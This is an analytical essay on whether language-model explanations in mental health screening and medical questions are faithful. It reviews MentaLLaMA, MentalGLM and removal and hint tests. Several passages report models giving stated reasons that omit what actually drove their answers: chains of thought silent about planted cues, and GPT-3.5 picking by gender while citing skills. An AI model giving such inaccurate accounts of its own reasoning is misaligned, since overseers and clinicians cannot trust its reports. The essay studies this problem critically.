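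The researchers assume that a label is correct if the dataset and ChatGPT agree on it. But ChatGPT's prompt already included the label, so its agreement is weak evidence. On CAMS, a dataset about the causes of depression and suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT agreed with the label more than 90% of the time when the prompt included it. When ChatGPT had to choose the cause itself, its F1 score was only 44%, even with expert examples in the prompt. F1 and agreement are different measures, but that difference can hardly explain such a large gap. ChatGPT must have written supporting reasons for many labels that it would not have chosen.

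The experts also had to justify the labels they were given. In one of their examples for T-SID, a person tweets that they "didn't kill myself" because of a song. The label is "suicide or self-harm tendency", and the expert's explanation treats the phrase as an immediate sign of suicidal thinking. The tweet might just as well be an exaggerated compliment to the singer, but the expert couldn't say so and still justify the label.

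Supplying the label was still a sensible way to make training data. In the earlier study, ChatGPT's explanations were least reliable when it had got the label wrong, and giving it the right label avoids many of those cases. Yang and colleagues also found, using an automatic measure, that ChatGPT's explanations were closer to the experts' when the prompt included the label and examples than when it included neither.

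But MentaLLaMA learned to give reasons from texts that didn't describe how any model had reached a label. One copy of MentaLLaMA could learn to answer "yes" because of the hopeless sentence, and another because of the forum's name. The training formula would reward both for writing the same explanation. For several datasets, ChatGPT's prompt included an instruction to consider the emotions in the post, so the second copy would probably learn to write about emotions rather than the forum.

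### The label comes before the reason

MentaLLaMA writes one token after another, so the template also determines what it produces first. The probability of a complete response is

P(label, explanation | post) = P(label | post) × P(explanation | post, label)

The explanation plays no part in the first factor. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.91 for the invented post. If the software picks the most probable token, it picks "Yes", and the model then writes an explanation for "Yes". If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will pick "No" about 9 times in 100, and the model will then write an explanation for "No". In both cases the software picks the label before the model writes any of the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the label.

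The explanation might still be accurate. To calculate the 0.91, the network turns the post into long lists of numbers, much as MentalBERT does, and it can reuse them when it writes the explanation. If the numbers for the last sentence pushed the model towards "Yes", they could also lead it to mention hopelessness. The label and the explanation would then have a common cause, and the explanation would contain something true about the label. But the training formula doesn't require this, since it only compares the model's explanation with ChatGPT's.

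Training a model to write explanations might also change what its labels depend on. To write about hopelessness and poor sleep, the model must detect them in the post, and it might then use them to choose the label. Researchers could test this by training a second copy of the model on labels alone and comparing the two. Neither the MentaLLaMA paper nor the MentalGLM paper reports such a comparison.

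The prompt in the ChatGPT study also asked for the label, a yes or no, before the reasons. Yang and colleagues call this method chain of thought, although the term normally means reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Putting the reasons first would at least give them a chance to influence the label.

### The consistency test

In the MentaLLaMA study, Yang and colleagues had too many explanations to check by hand, so they split each response at the word "Reasoning:" and fine-tuned MentalBERT to predict the label from the explanation alone, with a separate classifier for each dataset. Every classifier had an F1 score above 93.5% on ChatGPT explanations outside its training data. On the experts' explanations, nine classifiers scored above 94%. The classifier for the SAD dataset scored 86.6%. Some causes of stress in that dataset, such as "family" and "social relation", are hard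 to tell apart.

The researchers reasonably conclude that the explanations are highly consistent with their labels. The test was worth doing because a low score would have been a sign that many explanations were vague or supported the wrong label.

But the test can't measure faithfulness, because it uses neither the post nor the process that produced the label. Suppose someone had reversed all the depression labels before the researchers sent them to ChatGPT. Some responses would have called the label wrong, as with the pregnancy tweet. The rest would have explained why cheerful posts showed depression and hopeless ones didn't. A classifier trained on those explanations could recover the reversed labels with an equally high F1 score. An explanation can also pass this test by repeating its label in other words.

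Yang and colleagues also asked three PhD students in quantitative psychology to rate 200 of the explanations from 0 to 3. Most scored above 2.5 for consistency and above 2 for reliability, a scale on which invented symptoms lowered the score. The students also rated "professionality", or psychological soundness, using a list of depression symptoms drawn up with the help of the PHQ-9 and ranked by seriousness, with suicidal thoughts at the top. An explanation that left out a serious symptom scored 0. This standard is useful for screening because a worker sorting flags needs to know whether a post mentions suicide. Still, the students could only compare each explanation with the post and an expert's explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility.

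ChatGPT had written all 200 of those explanations. The researchers judged MentaLLaMA's own explanations with BARTScore, which uses a language model called BART to calculate how likely one text is given another. The reference texts were ChatGPT's explanations, so a high score means that MentaLLaMA's explanations resemble ChatGPT's. In the earlier ChatGPT study, Yang and colleagues found that the correlation between BARTScore and people's ratings of overall quality was 0.43 when ChatGPT's label was right and −0.04, practically zero, when it was wrong. BARTScore results are therefore weak evidence for the MentaLLaMA paper's claim that the model "generates human-level explanations", particularly for wrong flags.

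### The cost in accuracy

MentaLLaMA is less accurate than the classifiers, which makes it harder to recommend. For each dataset, the table compares the largest version, which has 13 billion parameters, with the best of four small classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa, MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa). All figures are F1 scores in percent, weighted by how common each label is.

| Dataset and task | MentaLLaMA (13B) | Best classifier |
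|---|---|---|
| Depression_Reddit, depression | 85.7 | 95.1 |
| CLPsych15, depression | 52.6 | 69.7 |
| Dreaddit, stress | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| Loneliness | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| SWMH, type of disorder | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| T-SID, type of disorder | 75.3 | 89.0 |
| SAD, cause of stress | 63.6 | 68.4 |
| CAMS, cause of depression or suicidal thoughts | 45.5 | 47.6 |
| MultiWD, areas of wellness | 75.1 | 76.7 |
| IRF, interpersonal risk factors | 76.5 | 76.7 |

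Yang and colleagues say that this version surpasses or approaches the best classifiers on 7 of the 10 test sets, where "approaches" means a gap of less than 5%. Their table shows it behind on all ten, though within five points on six. A smaller version of MentaLLaMA beat the best classifier on SWMH, with 75.6%.

The two depression datasets have some of the largest gaps, at 9 and 17 points. Random guessing would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed writers, so 52.6% is very poor. These rows matter more than the average for a service that wants to screen for depression.

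The comparison is also indirect, because MentaLLaMA's responses didn't always follow the template, which made it hard to extract the label with a simple rule. The researchers instead ran each response through the classifiers from the consistency test and counted their output as MentaLLaMA's label. If a response began with "Yes" but then gave reasons for "No", the score might reflect either answer. The classifiers' mistakes also affect the figures, though probably not by enough to explain a 17-point gap.

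The largest MentaLLaMA has more than 100 times as many parameters as MentalBERT, and Yang and colleagues accept that fine-tuning a small specialized model is still the most efficient way to get labels. A service might use a classifier for the label and MentaLLaMA for the reasons. The worker would then get the more accurate label, but the explanation would come from a model that had no part in producing that label.

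### MentalGLM

Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MentalGLM Series*, took the same approach with posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They chose three tasks. The closest to screening is sorting posts into high and low suicide risk. Another is identifying cognitive distortions, which are habits of thought such as jumping to the worst conclusion. The third, which the researchers call extracting "cognitive pathways", is sorting sentences into categories from cognitive behavioral therapy to show how a person's thoughts and reactions are connected.

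Experts wrote 78 explanations, 22 for suicide risk and 28 for each of the other two tasks. GPT-4 was given these examples and the correct labels, and it wrote explanations for all 9,251 samples. It agreed with the supplied label at least 95% of the time on each task, and experts corrected the rest. Zhai and colleagues repeated the consistency test with Chinese MentalBERT, a classifier trained on Chinese mental health posts, which had an F1 score above 98% on all three tasks.

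The researchers started from GLM-4, an open Chinese model with 9 billion parameters. They first trained it on about 47,000 samples from the MentaLLaMA collection, translated into Chinese, and then on 5,500 of their own. So ChatGPT wrote the originals of most of the explanations that MentalGLM learned from. Training on the translated samples alone was not enough, giving F1 scores of 66% for suicide risk and 16% for cognitive distortions.

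MentalGLM has two finished versions, one built on GLM-4 and the other on its chat version. This table gives their F1 scores in percent next to those of Chinese MentalBERT.

| Task | MentalGLM | MentalGLM-chat | Chinese MentalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | 79.20 | 85.12 | 81.30 |
| Cognitive distortions | 73.06 | 71.04 | 74.91 |
| Cognitive pathways, 4 broad categories | 79.41 | 80.55 | 79.22 |
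| Cognitive pathways, 19 narrow categories | 50.91 | 47.85 | 47.58 |

Unlike MentaLLaMA, MentalGLM can compete with the classifier. Zhai and colleagues say their models matched or outperformed existing ones, but a user would have to choose between two versions. The chat version did better than the classifier on suicide risk but was almost 4 points behind it on cognitive distortions. The paper reports a gap of only 1.85 points on cognitive distortions, but that figure is for the other version, which did worse than the classifier on suicide risk.

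The lead on suicide risk is also small in absolute terms. The test set has 250 posts, and the published precision and recall imply that 124 of them were high-risk. MentalGLM-chat found 103 of these and wrongly flagged 15 low-risk posts. Chinese MentalBERT found 100 and wrongly flagged 22. MentalGLM-chat therefore made ten fewer mistakes, which is encouraging, but the difference might not hold up on another 250 posts. It still missed 21 high-risk posts, and presumably generated an explanation for labelling each one low-risk.

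### Who rated MentalGLM's explanations

Two PhD students in psychology rated 100 explanations from MentalGLM-chat on a scale from 0 to 3. Of these, 50 were about cognitive pathways, 36 about cognitive distortions and only 14 about suicide risk. The students also rated 100 of the explanations that GPT-4 had written for the training data.

| Average rating out of 3 | MentalGLM-chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
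| Consistency | 2.73 | 2.53 |
| Reliability | 2.57 | 2.30 |
| Professionality | 1.92 | 2.03 |

For consistency, any explanation that supported its label got at least 1 point, and the remaining points were for clear and correct writing. The average of 2.73 therefore reflects style as much as logic. Professionality measured how well an explanation applied psychological theory to the writer's emotions and behavior. An explanation scored 2 if it largely fitted the theory and 1 if it tried to use theory but did so inaccurately.

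In a preprint, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that the explanations "lacked professionality" and described the raters as experts in psychology. In the published version, Zhai and colleagues specify that the raters were PhD students and call the professionality score slightly lower than GPT-4's. They report about 70% agreement between the two raters. With only two raters and 100 explanations, small differences between the models are weak evidence that one is better.

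An example in the paper's appendix shows how little a good explanation can prove. Someone writes that everyone who loves them will leave, and that even a dog would not want to be around a person so gloomy. The annotators label this "fortune teller error", which means predicting a bad future without evidence. MentalGLM gives the same label first and its reasons afterwards. According to its explanation, the person expects to grow old and die alone, but the post does not say that. The writer does speak of dying, but mentions a father who would struggle to understand and a mother who would be heartbroken.

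GPT-4 labeled the same post "overgeneralization", with the explanation that the writer stretches a few bad experiences into a rule about everyone. That explanation is at least as convincing as MentalGLM's, although by the annotators' standard MentalGLM's label is right and GPT-4's is wrong. Zhai and colleagues present the example as evidence that MentalGLM's analysis is more accurate and thorough, and argue that its explanations let users understand both the reasoning process and the decision. But they report no test of whether the prediction about being left affected MentalGLM's label, which would have required changing or deleting that sentence and running the model again. Yang and colleagues report no such test for MentaLLaMA either, so these studies don't show how faithful either model's explanations are.

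### A test on patients' writing

Zhai and colleagues also tested MentalGLM on 298 sentences written by 50 patients with mood disorders in the depression ward of Wuhan Mental Health Hospital. As a therapy exercise, the patients had described an upsetting event, their thoughts about it, their reactions, and how they might challenge their first thoughts. The model had to sort the sentences into the same cognitive-pathway categories as before.

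MentalGLM-chat's F1 score on patients' writing was 69.2% for the broad categories and 45.4% for the narrow ones, compared with 80.6% and 47.9% on Weibo. It did better than the other language models in the test, the best of which scored 64.3% and 42.4%. The comparison did not include Chinese MentalBERT, so it doesn't show whether a small classifier would have done as well.

The published paper presents the result as a sign of strong generalization and clinical potential. The result is good evidence that some of what MentalGLM learned from social media carries over to patients. But these patients already had a diagnosis, so the test can't measure how well the model would find people who need one. The test also scored only the labels, so a doctor on that ward who used MentalGLM would be relying on explanations that raters had judged only on social media posts.

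## Comparing explanations with clinicians' judgement

The students who rated MentalGLM scored finished explanations, so good writing could have raised the scores. In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) compared models' explanations with evidence that clinicians had marked themselves. Clinical psychologists and other licensed professionals read 1,017 English social media posts, highlighted the passages that expressed depression, and chose the symptoms they saw from a list of 12. The list included the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, hopelessness, social withdrawal and sensitivity to rejection.

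The researchers then asked three commercial language models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) whether each post showed signs of depression and, if so, why. They had selected posts that showed distress, and 56.5% of them contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so "yes" was usually a reasonable answer. The paper gives no figures for how often the models' labels were right, so we can't learn much from its results about the explanations models give when they wrongly flag a post.

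### The quality score

Bolegave and Bhattacharya combine three measures into one score:

quality = 0.3 × span recall + 0.4 × symptom F1 + 0.3 × coherence / 5

Span recall is the share of the passages (spans) highlighted by the experts that appear in the explanation, word for word or nearly so. Symptom F1 compares the symptoms in the explanation, which software finds by keyword, with the experts' list. GPT-4.1 rates the coherence of every explanation, including its own, from 1 to 5, based on clarity, logic and how well the explanation interprets the post. The weights reflect the advice of clinical experts, who considered the symptoms most important.

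In one of the paper's examples, the writer can barely function, goes days without eating and feels "not meant for this world". The experts marked five passages and five symptoms. GPT-4.1 quoted all five passages, for a span recall of 1. It named six symptoms, four of which were on the experts' list, for an F1 of 0.73. If the explanation's coherence rating was 5, it would score 0.30 + 0.29 + 0.30 = 0.89.

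Over all the posts, GPT-4.1 did less well. When the prompt contained no sample explanations (a zero-shot prompt), its score was

0.3 × 0.618 + 0.4 × 0.546 + 0.3 × 4.932 / 5 = 0.185 + 0.218 + 0.296 = 0.70.

Coherence accounts for 0.30 of that 0.70, and for about 0.30 of every other model's score, because GPT-4.1 gave nearly everything full marks for coherence. The table includes results for few-shot prompts, which contained four sample explanations. Gemini has no zero-shot result because its answers didn't follow the required format.

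| Model and prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence (out of 5) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.932 | 0.700 |
| Claude 3.7, zero-shot | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.936 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.987 | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, few-shot | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.934 | 0.717 |
| Claude 3.7, few-shot | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.952 | 0.670 |

The first two columns are more informative, but they have problems too. The models were prompted to use phrases from the post, so span recall partly measures how well they followed instructions. It also doesn't penalise irrelevant quotations, so a model that copied the whole post would score 1. This may be why GPT-4.1's recall fell when it had samples to imitate. Bolegave and Bhattacharya note that its zero-shot explanations were often longer and may have covered more of the post.

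The paper doesn't report how often two clinicians marked the same passages, so 0.618 is hard to judge. GPT-4.1 is doing as well as a colleague if a second psychologist would find only 60% of the passages the first one marked, but it is doing badly if she would find 95%.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Bolegave and Bhattacharya call span recall a measure of "faithfulness", meaning faithfulness to the evidence in the post. In research on automatic summaries, a summary is similarly called unfaithful if the original text doesn't support it. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) relies on their definition when it argues that a fluent rationale can be useful for suggesting hypotheses or helping annotators even if it doesn't identify the source of a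 decision.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful in the first sense and completely unfaithful in the second. Suppose a screening model has two parts. One part labels every post from r/depression "yes", regardless of its content. The other part writes the explanation, and always quotes exactly the passages that a psychologist would mark and names exactly the right symptoms. Its explanations would get a quality score of 1. If the developer changed the first part to flag long posts instead, the explanation for any post that both versions flagged would stay the same, and so would its score.

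An explanation that stated the real basis for the model's output, "this post comes from r/depression", would quote none of the marked passages and name none of the symptoms. With the lowest coherence rating, it would score 0.06. A developer who chose between the two explanations by quality score would pick the false one.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) also uses "faithfulness" in the first sense. The researchers had language models estimate the severity of post-traumatic stress from recorded interviews with people who responded to the World Trade Center attacks. Three graduate students then checked 359 claims in one model's explanations. By majority vote, 95.3% of the claims were supported by the person's words, and 88.6% drew a correct inference from them. Kaliosis and colleagues say they aimed to separate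 grounded estimates from "spurious reasoning", but acknowledge that their study doesn't address how the models arrive at their predictions.

The students also judged whether each claim overestimated or underestimated the severity of the symptoms. They agreed with each other only about as often as chance would predict, and the researchers dropped the question. So the students could check a claim against the transcript reasonably well, but they couldn't reliably judge whether it justified the severity the model had assigned.

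Asking more experienced readers to rate faithfulness may not help. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which isn't about mental health, four senior clinicians compared pairs of explanations for 50 cases. They agreed on which was more faithful slightly less often than expected by chance. They barely agreed on the quality of the reasoning either, so the comparison may have been too hard.

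### What a reviewer can do with a quotation

Agreement with experts still has practical value. An explanation that quotes the passages a clinician would mark shows the worker with 200 flags where to look, and she can check each quotation against the post. In the example above, GPT-4.1 listed a loss of interest or pleasure, which the experts had not, and cited the sentence about barely being able to function as evidence. The worker can see that this sentence doesn't mention interest or pleasure, discard the claim, and still act on the passage about not eating.

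She would have to read the rest of the post as well, because GPT-4.1's zero-shot explanations left out about 38% of the experts' passages.

An accurate quotation can also be poor evidence. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) sets out rules for what counts as evidence of a symptom in a depression interview. Under these rules, "My mother can't sleep at all" isn't evidence about the speaker's sleep, nor is insomnia in college if the question is about the present. The same rules would help the man who asked on r/depression about his brother. If the explanation quoted his description of his brother's symptoms, a reviewer could see that the flag was a mistake.

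A model might correctly answer that a patient has no sleep problems even though nobody mentioned sleep in the interview, which leaves it nothing to quote. Xu and colleagues tested three small commercial models on 87 questions about individual symptoms, using several kinds of prompt. Depending on the model and prompt, between 69% and 97% of the correct answers lacked sufficient evidence in the transcript. Requiring the models to find a decisive quotation before answering did not solve the problem. Telling them to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced the number of unsupported answers, but they then answered only 35% to 68% of the questions, and most of their correct answers still lacked support.

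The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample is small and a panel of language models decided what counted as sufficient evidence. Another language model had also reformatted most of the transcripts in the wider collection, and nobody had independently checked that their clinical meaning was preserved. But when people judged the evidence for some of the same questions, the average share of unsupported correct answers was 79%, close to the panel's 82%. The problem therefore seems common in these interviews. Xu and colleagues caution that an unsupported answer doesn't show how the model reasoned.

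Their study also gives a reason to distrust automatic ratings such as GPT-4.1's coherence scores. The researchers altered the evidence in some transcripts, for example by making a statement refer to someone else. Human annotators judged the altered evidence correctly 80% to 92% of the time, while individual language models were correct 4% to 28% of the time.

### Explanations of wrong labels

Rao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models*, had experts rate explanations of wrong labels as well as right ones. They trained a classifier to detect high suicide risk in transcripts of calls to a hotline in Hangzhou. They then gave GPT the transcripts and the classifier's labels and asked it to explain the labels. Two experts rated the explanations for 40 calls on a scale of 1 to 5. The sample included ten calls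 the classifier had correctly flagged, ten it had wrongly flagged, ten it had correctly left unflagged, and ten high-risk calls it had missed.

Explanations of correct labels got higher ratings for reasoning, completeness and clinical relevance. Clarity ratings were high even when the label was wrong. ChatGPT's explanations in the earlier study showed the same pattern.

Only about 1.5% of the hotline's calls were high-risk, and Rao and colleagues simulated this rate with 4 high-risk calls for every 270 others. Their classifier found 79% of the high-risk calls and labeled 79% of all calls correctly. That works out to about 3 correct flags and 58 wrong ones, so nearly all the explanations shown to an operator would be for wrong flags.

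The ratings are also better evidence about GPT than about the classifier. Rao and colleagues conclude that their model sometimes relies too heavily on negative emotional words. They may be right, but GPT's explanations can't establish this, because GPT was only justifying labels it had been given.

### Right label, wrong steps

*Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into 11 yes-or-no questions instead of rating whole explanations. The first was whether the writer of a tweet was describing their own state, the next nine covered the PHQ-9 symptoms, and the last was whether the tweet showed depression. Psychology professionals and trained students answered the first ten for 3,132 tweets, and the depression labels came from an existing dataset. The language models had to work through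 the same 11 questions in writing.

Llama 3.1 answered all 11 questions correctly more often than any other model, but it did so for only 39.5% of the tweets. Its F1 score for depression was 83.6%, so a correct label often came with at least one wrong step. If we treat its 11 scores as accuracies and assume the errors are independent, multiplying them gives 34%, so small error rates on each question are enough to explain the low total.

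The high scores on individual symptoms are also less impressive than they look. About 7.5% of the tweets showed the ninth PHQ-9 symptom, thoughts of death or self-harm. A model that always output "no" would therefore be right about 92.5% of the time, about two percentage points below Llama's score of 94.5%.

Shao and colleagues also compared tweets that contained "depression" or a related word with tweets that didn't. The models tended to flag too many tweets with such a word as depressed and to miss too many depressed tweets without one. The pattern held in the 1,082 hardest tweets, on which all five models had made at least one mistake. Llama missed 10% of the depressed tweets with such a word and 33% of those without one.

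The researchers then trained Llama to prefer responses that matched the experts on all 11 questions over responses that didn't. On the hardest tweets, the share of completely correct responses rose from zero to 24%, and false alarms fell. But Llama became worse at finding people who never call themselves depressed, and now missed 52% of the depressed tweets that didn't use the word.

A supervisor would want to know about this, and she couldn't learn it from a list of correctly identified symptoms. The comparison doesn't prove that the word itself changes the label, since tweets that contain it probably differ in other ways. Settling that would require experimenting on the input, as Afolabi and colleagues did with general medical questions.

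## Removing stated reasons and adding hints

Researchers can check a model's stated reasons by changing the input and running the model again. They can remove something the explanation cites, which should affect the answer if the model relied on it. They can also add a cue that no good explanation would rely on, such as a hint about which answer is right. If the answer changes to match the hint but the explanation still discusses only the patient, the explanation has left out something the model relied on.

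Neither test requires access to the model's internals, so researchers can run both on commercial systems. So far, researchers have mostly used general medical exam questions and questions about social stereotypes, not mental health screening.

### Cues that explanations leave out

The usual starting point is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same problem, Turpin's team planted misleading cues in prompts. Some prompts began with solved examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority figure. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought. Putting the reasons before the answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasons are complete.

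A planted cue can only reveal an influence that the researchers already suspected. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead looked for whichever parts of a question affected the answer. In their opening example, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills or age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

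For the main experiments, a second language model (GPT-4o) listed the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answered each version 50 times. The effect of an edit is

effect = Σ P′(y) × ln [P′(y) / P(y)],

where P(y) is the share of runs that gave answer y to the original question, P′(y) is the share after the edit, and the sum runs over the possible answers. If the shares stay the same, the effect is zero. In the nursing example, they were 26% and 74% before the swap and 70% and 30% after it, so the effect of gender was

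0.70 × ln (0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln (0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42.

Matton and colleagues refine these estimates with a statistical model that pools information across similar concepts, because 50 runs give a noisy result. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the explanations present it as a reason. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects, and negative if they favor concepts with little effect.

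Five of the stereotype questions had a clear answer in the text, such as who stayed in the car after one person got out. On these, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 0.95, so the method can recognize faithful explanations. On 30 medical exam questions, where the researchers only removed concepts, the scores were 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30. These scores are imprecise, and the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59.

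One of the medical questions is close to psychiatry. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. In hospital she is alert, oriented and anorexic, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model must choose the best long-term treatment from options that include cognitive behavioral therapy and inpatient psychiatric therapy. These are some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

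| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations citing it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who read these explanations would think that the vital signs and the refusal had determined the answer, but the largest influence was a factor missing from the explanations. The faithfulness score for this question was −0.27, though its interval includes zero.

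The method also found an influence that the researchers had not added. One stereotype question describes a Black man and a White woman and asks who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o usually declined to choose, and picked the woman, who was asking about prices, only 8% of the time. When the researchers removed race and gender from the question, it picked the same person 95% of the time. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned that race or gender had affected its choice. Developers may well train models to be cautious about suicide too, and a supervisor might never learn from the explanations how that caution affects the labels.

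These scores depend on the editing model, which sometimes makes mistakes. For example, when prompted to change only the race of the people in the drugs question, GPT-4o also changed their gender. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated.

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, applied the same measure to 20 medical exam questions, using GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models with six kinds of prompt. Most scores were low, and 16 of the 18 intervals included zero. Having the model explain itself after answering, as MentaLLaMA does, lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.17 to 0.06 and raised the smaller Llama's from 0.29 to 0.42. McMillan and colleagues conclude that prompting strongly affects faithfulness, but with so few questions these changes could easily be due to chance.

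### Removing one reason at a time

Afolabi and colleagues used a simpler removal test. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These were the latest public versions at the time, but all three companies have since released newer models. Each model had to give up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question, before choosing an answer. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and ran the model again.

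| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly at first | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that made a right answer wrong ("damage") | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that made a wrong answer right ("rescue") | 31% | 14% | 22% |

About nine times out of ten, then, the model gave the same answer without the passage it had cited. Afolabi and colleagues also point out that the rescue rate is higher than the damage rate for every model, meaning that removing a stated step "improved predictions more often than it harmed them". They conclude that the reasons were often unfaithful.

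But the two rates have very different denominators. ChatGPT-5 got only 8 questions wrong at first, so a rescue rate of 31% means a gain of about 2.5 questions. It got 92 right, so a damage rate of 5% means a loss of about 4.6. Claude gained about 2 and lost about 9.5, and Gemini gained about 2.4 and lost about 8. In absolute terms, the removals harmed more answers than they improved, which is why all three models became less accurate. (The paper's text puts Claude's drop at 1 percentage point and its results table at 8. The damage and rescue rates fit the table.)

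A rescue rate based on 8 to 14 questions is also very uncertain. The interval for the difference between damage and rescue excludes zero only for ChatGPT-5, and even that interval is wide, from −0.54 to −0.02. A model that got a question wrong may have been almost as likely to choose another option, so it could get the question right on a second try even if nothing had been removed. The study reports no control in which the models answered the same questions again without changes.

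So the rescue rates are weak evidence about faithfulness. The finding that only about 10% of removals changed the answer is more reliable, but it doesn't show that the reasons removed in the other 90% of cases played no part.

### Reasons that count together

Suppose a patient scores 3 on four items of the PHQ-9, 2 on two others and 0 on the rest. The total is 16, and a score of 10 or more is a positive screen. Deleting any one item leaves a total of at least 13, and deleting any two leaves at least 10, so the screen stays positive. By the removal test, none of the patient's answers caused the positive screen, even though the score is the sum of those answers.

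If a language model worked like this and truthfully listed all six symptoms as its reasons, removing them one at a time would make its explanation look completely unfaithful. Removing one reason shows whether the model needed it, given all the others. But listing six reasons doesn't usually imply that each one was necessary.

Exam questions make this problem worse because they often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In the example Afolabi and colleagues give, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and a blood smear shows microbes inside large bubbles in his white cells. A doctor who recognized the syndrome from the hair and the smear would keep her diagnosis if someone crossed out the infections, and we wouldn't accuse her of having made up a reason.

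The researchers didn't fully remove the infections, either. They replaced "recurrent bacterial infections" but left the next sentence's mention of the boy's multiple hospitalizations for bacterial infections. The model still received that information, so an unchanged answer wouldn't show whether the infections mattered.

Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one reason at a time misses interactions between reasons and therefore gives only a lower bound on their influence. That is right for joint causes, but random variation pushes the figure up, because some answers would have changed even if no reason had been removed.

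A better removal test would deal with both problems. Researchers could run the original input many times to see how often the answer changes by itself, and count only changes beyond that rate. They could remove all the cited passages together, then remove uncited passages of similar length, and compare the results. Where the model provides probabilities, they could compare those instead of the labels. If deleting the last sentence of the invented post lowered the probability of depression from 0.91 to 0.65, the label would still be "yes", but the drop would show that the sentence had affected the model's output.

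Another approach is to edit the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them. McMillan and colleagues summarize this work as finding that the final answer often stayed the same. Such edits test whether a model used the text it wrote, whereas Afolabi and colleagues tested whether a model needed the facts it cited.

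### Symptoms did worst

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used a similar test with more questions and mostly smaller models. They gave 150 MedQA questions to GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two models with medical training, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM. Each model named the key clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and counted it as causal if the answer changed.

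Overall, 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test. The share ranged from 13% for MiniMax to 33% for DeepSeek. Medical training made no obvious difference, since MedGemma scored 23% and OpenBioLLM 28%.

The results for each type of concept are more relevant to screening. Only 19.2% of cited symptoms drove the answer, compared with 31.8% of anatomical concepts such as a heart defect. Diagnostic findings, diseases and treatments fell in between. Bolla and colleagues advise clinicians to be careful with explanations that rely mainly on symptoms.

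Almost every explanation in psychiatry cites symptoms. A cardiologist can check a model's stated reasons against a scan, but there is no equivalent for depression, and all nine items of the PHQ-9 are symptoms. When MentaLLaMA or GPT-4.1 explains a depression label, it cites hopelessness, poor sleep or loss of interest. If symptoms are the reasons that models are most likely to cite when their predictions don't depend on them, explanations in mental health screening could be less faithful than those in the rest of medicine.

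But the 19.2% might not apply to mental health screening. It comes from 156 cited concepts, about 30 of which changed the answer when removed. The researchers sorted concepts into categories by fixed rules, and in their worked example the "symptom" is a newborn's small jaw and cleft palate, which has little in common with a person's account of feeling hopeless. In an exam question, test results or anatomy can also support the diagnosis after a symptom is removed. A Reddit post usually contains neither, so each symptom might matter more. But depressive symptoms tend to occur together, so a post that mentions five could keep its label if any one were removed.

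Random variation is a problem here too. Bolla and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times, and on average between 73% and 96% of the runs agreed, depending on the model. Some of the answers that changed after a deletion would therefore have changed anyway. In the worked example, GPT-4o-mini cited "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", and the researchers counted both as causal. The paper prints a shortened version of the patient's description, and neither term appears in it, so it isn't clear what the researchers deleted.

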